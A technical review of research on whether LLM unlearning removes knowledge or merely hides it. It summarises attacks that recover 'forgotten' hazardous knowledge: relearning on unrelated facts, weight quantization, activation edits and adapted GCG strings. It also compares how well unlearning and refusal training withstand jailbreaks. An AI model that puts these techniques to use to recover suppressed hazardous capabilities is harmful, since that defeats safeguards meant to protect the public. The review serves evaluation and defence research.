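*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal by comparing the real world with a hypothetical one in which the fact is different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but in the hypothetical world it was founded in 1949 and every training document gives that year. Developers train a model in each world and apply the same unlearning method to both. If the method removes the fact, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model came from. The weights may still differ because training involves chance, but the difference can't depend on the year.

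Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning process. The criterion is

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=H(Y)-H\big(Y\mid U(\theta)\big)=0.$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If the two years are equally likely, $H(Y)$ is one bit, and the mutual information is the part of that bit that someone could in principle work out from the weights. If an attacker picks the right year 90% of the time, the weights must hold at least 0.53 bits. If an attacker does no better than a coin flip, the weights may still hold the answer, since a better attack might recover it.

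A model that merely refuses to give the year fails this standard. A model that has learned to avoid the true year also fails, because an attacker can find the answer by checking which year it avoids. Gradient ascent and NPO risk this second failure because they push the true answer's probability towards zero.

Deeb and Roger apply the criterion only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to tell that the World Health Organization wasn't founded a million years ago, and unlearning one fact shouldn't change that.

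### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger look for an attack that extracts the answers, because measuring the mutual information directly would mean training many models on altered histories. They start with a list of independent facts, chosen so that someone who knew all but one still couldn't guess the last. For instance, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man.

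The tester randomly splits the list into two parts, $T$ and $V$, and applies the unlearning method to both. The tester then retrains the unlearned model on $T$, with the correct answers, and tests it on $V$. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold these facts, retraining on $T$ should weaken that tendency and bring back the facts in $V$ too. If unlearning removed the facts in $V$ from the weights, retraining should not bring them back, because $T$ contains no information from which the model could relearn them.

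A developer who wants removal is therefore looking for the method

$$U^*=\arg\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

This has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but the attacker may change the weights. Retraining on $T$ is only one possible attack, so its result is a lower bound on the inner maximum.

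Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU, and "random incorrect answer", which trains the model on sentences that state each wrong option as if it were true. They used ordinary sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so a method could not pass by suppressing one format. In each test, the attacker had the model's weights and 628 facts with their answers, and the exam had 157 questions.

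They report the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same retraining.

| Facts | Where the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | pretraining | above 88% |
| MMLU questions, grouped into categories with little in common | pretraining | above 88% |
| 785 WMDP questions, without skill questions and near-duplicates | pretraining | above 88% |
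| Random birth years for invented people | fine-tuning just before unlearning | below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer, high for RMU |

For the facts from pretraining, these rates come from models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem, so the retain term alone probably does not explain the rates. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical events so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. Sampling error in the accuracies is up to about 5.5 percentage points, and choosing the best result from several retraining runs slightly favours the attacker, but neither is large enough to change the conclusion.

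For the birthdays, by contrast, retraining brought back almost nothing after unlearning with gradient difference or random incorrect answer. Recovery rates were below 35%, and because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the retrained models got fewer than 35% of the questions right. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result because some names appeared twice with different birth years. Deeb and Roger found and fixed the error after a reviewer's question.

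Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Their evidence comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that TOFU, which also relies on facts added by fine-tuning, makes unlearning look more robust than it is. That may be partly why Chen and colleagues recovered so little on TOFU.

A low recovery rate is evidence of removal only if retraining would have recovered hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested this on a model that they knew contained hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned them unchanged. Accuracy was then 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

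The test could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, since exposing one fact might not expose the others. The test also works only for facts that are independent of each other. The ability to write code is hard to divide into two unrelated halves, as is much of what makes a model dangerous.

### Two ways to count what came back

The recovery rate is one of two common summaries. The other is the share of the gap closed, meaning how much of the accuracy lost in unlearning returns after retraining. Suppose that a model scores 70% on a four-option test, 30% after unlearning and 62% after retraining, and that the same retraining leaves the original model at 70%. Then

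$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{62}{70}\approx 89\%,\qquad \text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{62-30}{70-30}=80\%.$$

The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge remains when little is left, because it counts correct guesses. A model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 36%. The model in the example already had a rate of 43% before retraining.

The share of the gap closed is unreliable when unlearning did little. If unlearning lowered accuracy only from 70% to 66% and retraining raised it to 69%, the share would be 75%, but the three-point gain is only about five answers on a 157-question exam. The recovery rate would be 99%, which correctly indicates that nearly all of the knowledge was there throughout.

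The share can also overstate how much knowledge was recovered, because retraining on multiple-choice questions may improve any model's test technique. If retraining had raised the original model's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the recovery rate in the example would fall to 79%, while the share would stay at 80% because it doesn't account for the original model's gain. It is best to have all the accuracies, including the score from guessing, and to treat either ratio as shorthand for them.

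### Relearning from a few examples or related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, give the attacker much less than 628 facts. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model but has only a small amount of text, which does not contain the answers.

In some experiments, the relearning text was part of the forget set. In one set, Phi-1.5, a small model, had unlearned ten of TOFU's authors, and the attacker trained it on questions and answers about them with every mention of one book per author removed. In another, Llama-2-7B had unlearned Harry Potter, and the attacker trained it on passages without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When the unlearning had been light, the retrained models produced the missing titles and the missing name in more than 70% of attempts. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, and longer relearning sometimes reduced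 it.

In a more realistic case, the attacker had only general information from public articles related to 15 WMDP questions. Hu and colleagues asked the models 70 questions without answer options, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning. Versions of gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO that change only a small set of added weights lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.7, and relearning raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2. The grade reflects how relevant and good a reply appears, not how many correct facts it contains.

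A toy experiment suggests how retraining on part of an unlearned text can bring back the rest. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it unlearn the lists, and retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, the longest relearning run brought "Mark" back in every test. With three occurrences, "Mark" came back in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the link between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also made "Mark" likely again.

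The text has to be related to the forgotten material in some way. In the same toy setting, lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, while gibberish did so in only 9%. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the content is related. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that a shared topic plays a limited role and that shared sentence structure matters more. Harmless text brought back less when the forget set had more varied structure. If that is right, some earlier results on "related" text are partly due to benchmark questions and answers that tend to follow a template.

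In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning an RMU model on five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning. Such a fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, but a slow recovery is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for how long relearning should take if the knowledge is gone, although a model retrained without the data would supply one. Methods that make fine-tuning itself slower can also slow relearning without removing any knowledge.

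### Rounding the weights and probing the activations

One test that needs no text is to quantize the model, which means rounding its weights to fewer possible values. Companies often do this to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels by gradient ascent or NPO. For the methods with a retain term, the models at full precision kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

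This happens because these methods change the weights very little. The rounding step is $\Delta=\max|w|/2^{N-1}$, where $w$ are the weights and $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, rounding erases the change. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6, so more of the changes survive, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that 8-bit models behaved much like the full-precision ones.

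Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so if knowledge of the novels returns afterward, that is unusually clean evidence that it was hidden rather than removed. As expected, the retrained reference's score for reproducing text from the novels barely changed, from 14.3 out of 100 at full precision to 13.6 at 4 bits. The score of one model that had unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain term rose from 13.0 to 75.6.

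If rounding the weights brings back no knowledge, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Gradient ascent without a retain term passed this test because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it should have kept. A developer can also pass by changing the weights more, which doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made larger, targeted changes and found that rounding recovered less, although one of the resulting models lost nearly all its accuracy on two tests of factual and truthful answers.

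Another approach is to look for the knowledge in a model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the activations as the model processes the question. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the answer, provided that the probe didn't learn it during its own training. Failure is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights, because a model can store a fact that doesn't appear in its activations for that question. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on RMU models even though jailbreaks can recover the knowledge.

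A tester can also alter the model's activations and check whether its answers reveal the forgotten knowledge. Chen and colleagues obscured the part of the question that named the forgotten person, measured how the activations changed, and fed the difference back in while the model answered. For a Llama-3 model that had unlearned 30 people by gradient ascent, overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.27 to 0.54. In other cases it made answers worse, so failing to recover knowledge this way is again weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

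### Tampering tests as predictors of unseen attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that providers should test whether fine-tuning can recover knowledge even when a model is closed and no outsider can access its weights. Nobody can try every prompt, so a prompt-based test finds only some of the ways a model can fail. An attack that is stronger than any prompt may give a safer estimate of the worst case.

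"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" tested whether attacks that alter a model's activations or weights can indicate how much knowledge an unforeseen prompt attack could recover. The study ran six of these tampering attacks and five prompt attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology. The prompt attacks stood in for ones not yet invented. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two tampering attacks that used fine-tuning recovered at least as much WMDP accuracy as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that the team members building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65.

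Fine-tuning therefore mostly provides a cautious upper estimate, and it is less useful for predicting which model a prompt attack will break most easily. Fine-tuning on harmless text, deleting minor weights and disturbing the activations were more useful for this, because their success correlated with that of the prompt attacks. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all eleven attacks, which suggests that many attacks exploit the same weaknesses. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only slightly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

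All 65 models descend from one original, and most are snapshots from the same few training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent cases. The two strongest fine-tuning attacks also trained the model on biology papers, including some from the forget set. That is acceptable for a provider who wants a safe upper estimate, but not for testing whether knowledge was hidden, because the papers may have taught the model part of what it then appeared to recall.

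### Whether retraining reveals knowledge or teaches it

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the whole family of tests. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions from the same set rose substantially, although it had never undergone unlearning and could not have remembered the authors. The invented biographies evidently share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improves in the same way, the tester can't tell how much of the gain is recall.

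They extend the objection to prompts. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP questions, and it reaches about 55% on the biology set. Storing that many answers would take

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\ \text{bits},$$

and a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry $100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500$ bits. The string is therefore long enough to hold the answers, though this doesn't show that it does, and the attackers had searched for it with fewer than ten questions.

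Feng and colleagues made a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct memorize the biology test, then used the copy to search for a string. Placing this string before the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers over from the copy, or it may have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

The objection is strongest against tests that use material close to the exam and much weaker against rounding, which adds no information to the model. Deeb and Roger's test falls in between. They designed it to avoid teaching the model the answers, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored only 31.2% on them. They have no such control for the historical events or the WMDP questions, because they lacked a model that was good enough to take the exam but hadn't been trained on the subject. There,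 they rely on having chosen facts that don't help a model infer one another. I would be surprised if leakage explained a recovery rate of 88% on unrelated dates, but it could account for a few points. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report how much information an attack puts into the model, which would at least make leakage measurable.

### Correct answers without the knowledge behind them

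The second objection is that a model can regain its benchmark score without regaining usable knowledge. With the 100-token string, the model Feng and colleagues tested answered 53.9% of the biology questions correctly when it chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Fine-tuning produced a similar gap, especially for NPO. Accuracy returned when Feng and colleagues scored the letters, but much less when they scored the text of the options. Hu and colleagues had also found that relearning easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

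A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 checked the written answers by hand. It altered the activations of two Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, one unlearned with RMU and the other with a variant of RMU. This closed 57% and 61% of the gap on the WMDP biology questions, but only 40% and 47% of the changed answers came with reasoning that supported the correct option. The rest contradicted themselves, made no sense or gave the right letter without support. However, even the answers that these models had got right all along were sound only 60 to 63% of the time, so much of the incoherence came from damage caused by unlearning.

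In the same study, one model scored 26% on the biology questions after unlearning with gradient difference, and training it on school mathematics raised this to 54%. Its MMLU score rose from 25% to 55% at the same time. Unlearning had left the model unable to answer questions on any subject, and the mathematics training restored that general ability. The biology gain suggests that the biology was still in the weights, since school mathematics doesn't teach it, but it isn't evidence that the method had specifically hidden biology.

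If a model picks the right answers to multiple-choice questions far more often than chance, and neither the attack nor clues in the wording supplied them, then its weights still carry information about the answers. The unlearning therefore fails Deeb and Roger's criterion, even if the model's explanations are garbled. But picking the right letters isn't enough to establish that the model could help an attacker. A return to 60% on WMDP may overstate that danger considerably, and measuring by how much requires someone competent to check the model's written answers.

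## Unlearning and refusal training compared on the same models

Even if unlearning only hides knowledge, it may hide it better than refusal training does. Researchers test this by applying unlearning to one copy of a model and refusal training to another, then attacking both copies in the same way. Unlearning has usually done better when attackers could change only the prompt. When they could also change the activations or weights, one unlearning method did somewhat better than refusal training and another did worse.

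### Jailbreaks on unseen questions

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, asked whether a model that unlearns the answers to some harmful questions also stops answering others. They took 200 questions from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, trained on a random 100 and kept the other 100 for testing. Each training question came with a refusal and with a harmful answer that a model without safeguards had written. The retain set was 1,000 ordinary dialogues, and the training data contained no jailbreaks.

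They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with supervised refusals, DPO, RMU, circuit breakers and a method they call Safe Unlearning, which adds supervised refusals to NPO. They ran DPO twice, because its results depended heavily on $\beta$. A classifier then judged whether each reply was harmful. For Llama, the percentages were:

| Training | Hand-written jailbreaks | Strings of odd characters (GCG) | Prompts refined after each reply (PAIR) | Opening words of a compliant answer | Refusals of harmless questions |
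|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues only | 67.8 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 4.0 |
| Supervised refusal | 54.3 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 24.1 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0.2 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 29.6 |

The first four columns of figures give the success rate of attacks on the 100 unseen questions. The last column gives refusals of 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, from a test called XSTest.

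Supervised refusal barely helped against most of these attacks, and it gave no protection when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer. On Mistral it did better against hand-written jailbreaks, cutting their success rate from 74.2% to 27.3%, but 84% of GCG attacks still worked. Safe Unlearning reduced the success rate to 1.7% for hand-written jailbreaks and 5% for GCG. RMU was weaker on Mistral, where PAIR attacks succeeded 52% of the time.

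The starting rates may exaggerate how vulnerable the released models are. Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the "dialogues only" models on the retain set so that all versions would have seen the same ordinary text, and they note that this may have weakened the models' existing refusals. The comparison between methods is fairer, because every method started from the same model and data. But a company would train refusals on far more than 100 examples, including known jailbreaks.

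Over-refusal rates don't distinguish unlearning from refusal training in this experiment. On Llama, Safe Unlearning refused 29.6% of the harmless questions, while supervised refusal refused only 4.4%. On Mistral, Safe Unlearning refused only 7.2%. Circuit breakers had the best balance of safety and over-refusal on Llama, where they refused 5.2% of the harmless questions and no attack in the table succeeded more than 7% of the time.

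### Why the effect spreads to other topics

Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this spread a ripple effect. They explain it by noting that a jailbreak changes the question much more than the answer. When they plotted the original model's activations, plain harmful questions formed one cluster, while the same questions inside jailbreaks formed new clusters elsewhere. A model that has learned to refuse the plain questions may therefore fail to recognize the jailbroken ones. The answers stay similar however the attacker words the question, so making an answer unlikely protects against many prompts at once.

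Unlearning spreads from one topic to another because harmful answers resemble each other. In the plots, harmful answers on different subjects lay close together and apart from harmless ones. They also shared phrases and some of the same steps, so lowering the probability of one harmful answer lowers that of others. In an answer to an unseen question, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. Openings such as "Here are some ways" also became very unlikely in harmful answers, but "Here" still had a probability of 0.93 at the start of a reply about business etiquette in Japan.

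They measured the effect on whole answers with perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big).$$

Here $y_i$ is word $i$ of an $n$-word answer, and $y_{<i}$ is the words before it. A perplexity of 2 means the model gives each word a typical probability of one half. Llama's perplexity on harmful answers to the unseen questions was 1.71 with dialogues only, 1.74 after supervised refusal and about 589,000 after Safe Unlearning.

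A high perplexity means that the model is very unlikely to write that particular answer. This is also true when knowledge is only suppressed, so the rise in perplexity doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The same uncensored model wrote the answers for training and for this measurement, so part of the rise may reflect that model's style.

An answer about theft contains no instructions for making a bomb, so unlearning it seems unlikely to erase the facts behind such instructions. The model more likely learned a general tendency not to produce harmful answers. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as how a city's water supply works, and Mistral to 99%. That is good for users, but it also suggests that much of the underlying knowledge remained. If one shared tendency suppresses all the topics, retraining on a few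 answers might bring back the rest, just as retraining on some facts brought back other, independent facts in Deeb and Roger's test.

The ripple effect was weaker for harms that don't depend on a definite set of steps. Many of the successful PAIR attacks were requests for persuasive writing, such as an article disputing the death toll of a genocide, and a model can write such a piece in many different ways. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues also attacked the unlearned Llama with 240 questions from 16 risk categories, many of the failures involved subtle bias, or requests whose harmfulness depends on context or on the developer's policy.

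### Where unlearning ends and refusal begins

DPO is a standard way to train refusals, but with a small $\beta$ it was about as robust as the unlearning methods against prompt-based attacks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues count DPO as unlearning when its settings make harmful answers improbable enough. This makes it partly true by definition that unlearning beats refusal training. Their results support the narrower claim that training that directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, or disrupts the activations behind them, resists jailbreaks better than training that only raises the probability of a refusal.

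Other papers count refusal training as a form of unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) treats training towards explicit rejections as one of three families of unlearning. *DualOptim+* (2026) goes further and describes ordinary supervised safety training as equivalent to targeted unlearning. Its forget set is 2,000 safety instructions, and its retain set is 20,000 ordinary instructions. The paper presents the result as erasing harmful knowledge, but its main measure is how often a classifier judges replies safe, which can rise through refusals alone even if the model keeps the knowledge.

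*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) combines refusal training and unlearning as separate objectives. Refusal training teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, while the unlearning loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), penalizes the answer itself. The paper uses both on the grounds that refusal training does not directly remove harmful knowledge. That is a sound reason, although adding NPO doesn't guarantee removal either.

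### Refusals trained on known jailbreaks

Refusal training is a stronger baseline for unlearning when it includes jailbreak prompts. In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2-7B-chat in three ways and trained a copy of the model to refuse the prompts that worked. They excluded a fourth attack, which rewrites requests to be persuasive, from this training.

Their own method, Eraser, applies gradient ascent to harmful answers for the 520 requests in AdvBench, another standard collection. It surrounds each request with random text to imitate a jailbreak and stops pushing once the answers are unlikely enough. Two other terms preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless questions about things that the harmful answers mention, such as the ordinary uses of a chemical. They also tested CAT, an adversarial training method that disturbs the numerical representation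 of a prompt instead of its words. The first four columns below give attack success on AdvBench, in percent:

| Model | Role-play prompt | Evolving prompts (AutoDAN) | Odd characters (GCG) | Persuasion | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6 | 24.6 | 40.6 | 67.3 | 8.0 |
| Trained to refuse jailbreaks | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.6 | 13.7 | 49.0 |
| CAT | 1.2 | 10.7 | 13.1 | 56.0 | 29.3 |
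| Eraser | 0.6 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

Eraser and the refusal-trained model did about equally well on the three attacks used in refusal training. Eraser did better on the persuasion attack, and its advantage grew on 417 new requests about the same topics, where persuasion succeeded 8.2% of the time against Eraser and 18.0% against the refusal-trained model. These requests only reword topics from the training data, so they are a weaker test of generalization than the HarmBench split.

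The biggest difference was in over-refusal. The test used 150 harmless questions about the dangers and legal risks of harmful topics, or about how to dissuade someone from them. When asked about the hazards of firearms, for example, Eraser listed several, while the refusal-trained model declined to answer. Eraser's training data included harmless questions close to such topics, but Lu and colleagues describe no comparable examples in the refusal-trained model's data. In the HarmBench experiment, supervised refusal did have a retain set, and its over-refusal rate was at most 5.6%. The gap between 49% and 8.7% may therefore be due more to the choice of retain data than to the difference between unlearning and refusal training.

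Lu and colleagues expect unlearning to generalize because different answers to the same question have much in common. Forgetting one answer, even one written by another model, should weaken the others, and every jailbreak for that question depends on those answers. To check how much the content of the forgotten text mattered, they applied gradient ascent to random strings of tokens. Without the repair terms, which restore the model's general ability, this lowered the role-play attack's success from 19.6% to 5.4% but also lowered average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 63.6% to 61.7%. With the repair terms, attack success rose back to 19.0%. When they used harmful answers as the forget set with the same repair terms, attack success was 0.6%.

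This control shows that damage to a model can look like safety, because a model that is bad at following instructions is also bad at following harmful ones. It also shows that Eraser's protection depends on the harmful answers and isn't just a side effect of damage. However, it doesn't show whether Eraser removes harmful knowledge or suppresses it, since a model trained to avoid those answers would give the same result.

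*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 520 requests but protects general ability differently. Its method, CKU, scores the units in certain layers by how much they matter for ordinary instructions, freezes the top 80% and applies gradient ascent to the rest. The paper compares CKU with Eraser, Safe Unlearning, circuit breakers and refusal training on jailbreaks, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

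On Llama 3, the role-play prompt succeeded 3.1% of the time against the original model, 0.4% against the refusal-trained model and never against CKU. AutoDAN succeeded 18.7%, 6.5% and 6.0% of the time, so CKU resisted it on about three more of the 520 requests than the refusal-trained model did. GCG succeeded less often against the refusal-trained model (1.9%) than against CKU (2.7%). On the 417 reworded requests, AutoDAN succeeded 9.8% of the time against CKU and 13.9% against the refusal-trained model, a larger gap than on the 520 requests.

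Without a safety instruction at the start, attacks that changed how the model samples its words succeeded 69% of the time against CKU and 77% against refusal training. CKU also preserved general ability better. Its average score across six benchmarks was 61.2, the same as the original model's to one decimal place, while refusal training scored 60.1.

Li, Shi and colleagues also attribute the protection to similarities between answers to the same question, but their results are weaker evidence than Eraser's. They count an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase, which wrongly includes harmless nonsense and misses harmful replies that begin with an apology. They used three fixed strings for GCG instead of searching for new ones against each model, and they report no over-refusal rate. CKU may well protect general ability better than refusal training, but these figures don't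 establish a large advantage against jailbreaks.

### RMU, NPO and DPO on the same hazardous topics

Łucki and colleagues compared forgetting and refusing with much greater access to the models. They used the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had released, and trained NPO and DPO versions from the same original model. The WMDP training texts are mostly papers, so they had GPT-4 write questions about them. DPO trained the model to prefer one of 80 refusals to the correct answer on hazardous topics, and the correct answer to a refusal on harmless ones. NPO trained the model to forget the correct answers to the same hazardous questions.

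DPO represents safety training here, but it trained the model to refuse only the hazardous topics, not harmful requests in general. The comparison is fairer because all three methods had the same target. All three also brought the WMDP biology score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The testers could read and change the weights and activations, and they had the original model for comparison. The table shows percent accuracy on the biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

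| What the test probes | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished model, without any attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Whether ten unrelated training examples restore the answers | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Whether five forget-set examples restore them | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Whether they return when certain directions in the activations are missing | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Whether they return without a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
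| Whether one fixed text before every question restores them | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Whether earlier layers already contain them | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

The "unrelated" examples came from the retain set, which covers subjects such as general biology and doesn't overlap with the forget set. Fine-tuning on ten of them closed 92% of the gap for RMU, 80% for DPO and 66% for NPO. With 1,000, all three models recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues therefore conclude that unlearning is vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as safety training, and they question whether unlearning has practical benefits over safety training.

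In every test except the last, refusal training with DPO fell between the two unlearning methods, with RMU recovering the most and NPO the least. With the selected directions removed from its activations, the RMU model did slightly better than the original, while the NPO model regained just under half of what it had lost. Łucki and colleagues see this as a sign that NPO unlearned more deeply. But the NPO model recovered fully after 1,000 harmless examples, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights but harder to reach.

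Unlearning did do better in the last test, which projects each layer's activations onto the vocabulary to show which answer they favor. In the original model, the correct answers became readable at layer 19. DPO left many of them readable before the final layer: 48.2% at the best layer according to the results table, or 56% according to the paper's text. RMU stayed close to chance at every layer. So DPO seems to act mainly on how the model turns an answer into output, while RMU disrupts the computation earlier. But the RMU model's answers came back completely once the testers removed the disruption.

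The methods also lowered MMLU scores by different amounts, from 58.1% for the original model to 57.1% with RMU, 52.1% with NPO and 49.7% with DPO. RMU lowered the score least and was the easiest to undo. It is hard to tell how much of NPO's greater robustness comes from the damage it did, because a weaker model may also recover fewer answers. Removing directions from the NPO model lowered its MMLU score further, to 45.6%, so that test probably understates how much biology knowledge remained.

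### What the attacker can change

Both sets of results can be true because they mostly concern different attackers. In the HarmBench, Eraser and CKU experiments, attackers changed the prompt, the opening words of the answer or the way the model sampled its words. Some used the model's gradients to find better prompts, but none changed its weights or activations. Łucki and colleagues could also retrain the model or alter its activations while it was answering. Unlearning that makes knowledge hard to reach from any prompt but leaves it in the weights will do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second.

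Unlearning that only suppresses knowledge can therefore still help the provider of a closed model, the case RMU's developers had in mind, but it helps much less with an open-weight model.

An attack's success may depend on whether it was adapted to the unlearning method, as well as on the attacker's access to the model. Finding the fixed text in the table required access to the model's internals, but using it requires only a prompt, and it raised RMU's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. Earlier researchers had reported that RMU resisted GCG, the search for odd strings. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search because RMU disturbs the activations in a way that interferes with the standard version. They needed only six questions to find a text that worked across the benchmark. The HarmBench, Eraser and CKU experiments used attacks that nobody had adapted to the unlearning method under test, so the low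 success rates may not hold against adapted attacks.

The experiments also measure success differently: an attack in the HarmBench experiment succeeded only if the model wrote a reply that a classifier judged harmful, whereas the WMDP score counts only whether the model picks the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. The texts that raised the RMU model's WMDP score the most did not necessarily restore its ability to hold a conversation. Some texts from the same search did restore it, but the model's answers were then often wrong and overconfident.

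The two studies agree more closely on DPO than their conclusions suggest. In the HarmBench experiment, DPO with a small $\beta$ did about as well as the unlearning methods, while supervised refusals, which Łucki and colleagues didn't test, clearly did worst. In the tests with weight access, DPO again performed within the range of the unlearning methods.

### Later tests and remaining limits

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, tested CKU and several other unlearning methods under later fine-tuning. They measured how often each model's replies to jailbreaks contained refusal words, then fine-tuned the models and measured again. They also fine-tuned the original chat models, which already had refusal training, in the same way.

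| Model | Original, before → after | CKU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 → 54.8 | 87.7 → 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.6 → 70.7 | 93.5 → 80.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 67.4 → 56.9 | 88.9 → 79.1 |

The original models also lost refusals after the retraining, although Li, Li and colleagues describe its effect on CKU as a collapse in safety. CKU's lead over the original model in refusal rate shrank from about 14 points to about 10 on Llama and grew slightly on both Qwen models. CKU did worse on their other measure for Qwen-3-8B, where the average harmfulness of its replies, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.33 to 2.31, close to the original model's 2.71 after the same retraining. Plain gradient ascent fared worse than CKU on Qwen2.5-3B, where its refusal rate fell from 79.6% to 57.7%, almost as low as the original model's.

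These results suggest that later fine-tuning can weaken CKU but does not always remove its advantage over the original model. They are hard to compare with the results of Łucki and colleagues because Li, Li and colleagues describe the retraining data both as harmless and as part of the forget set.

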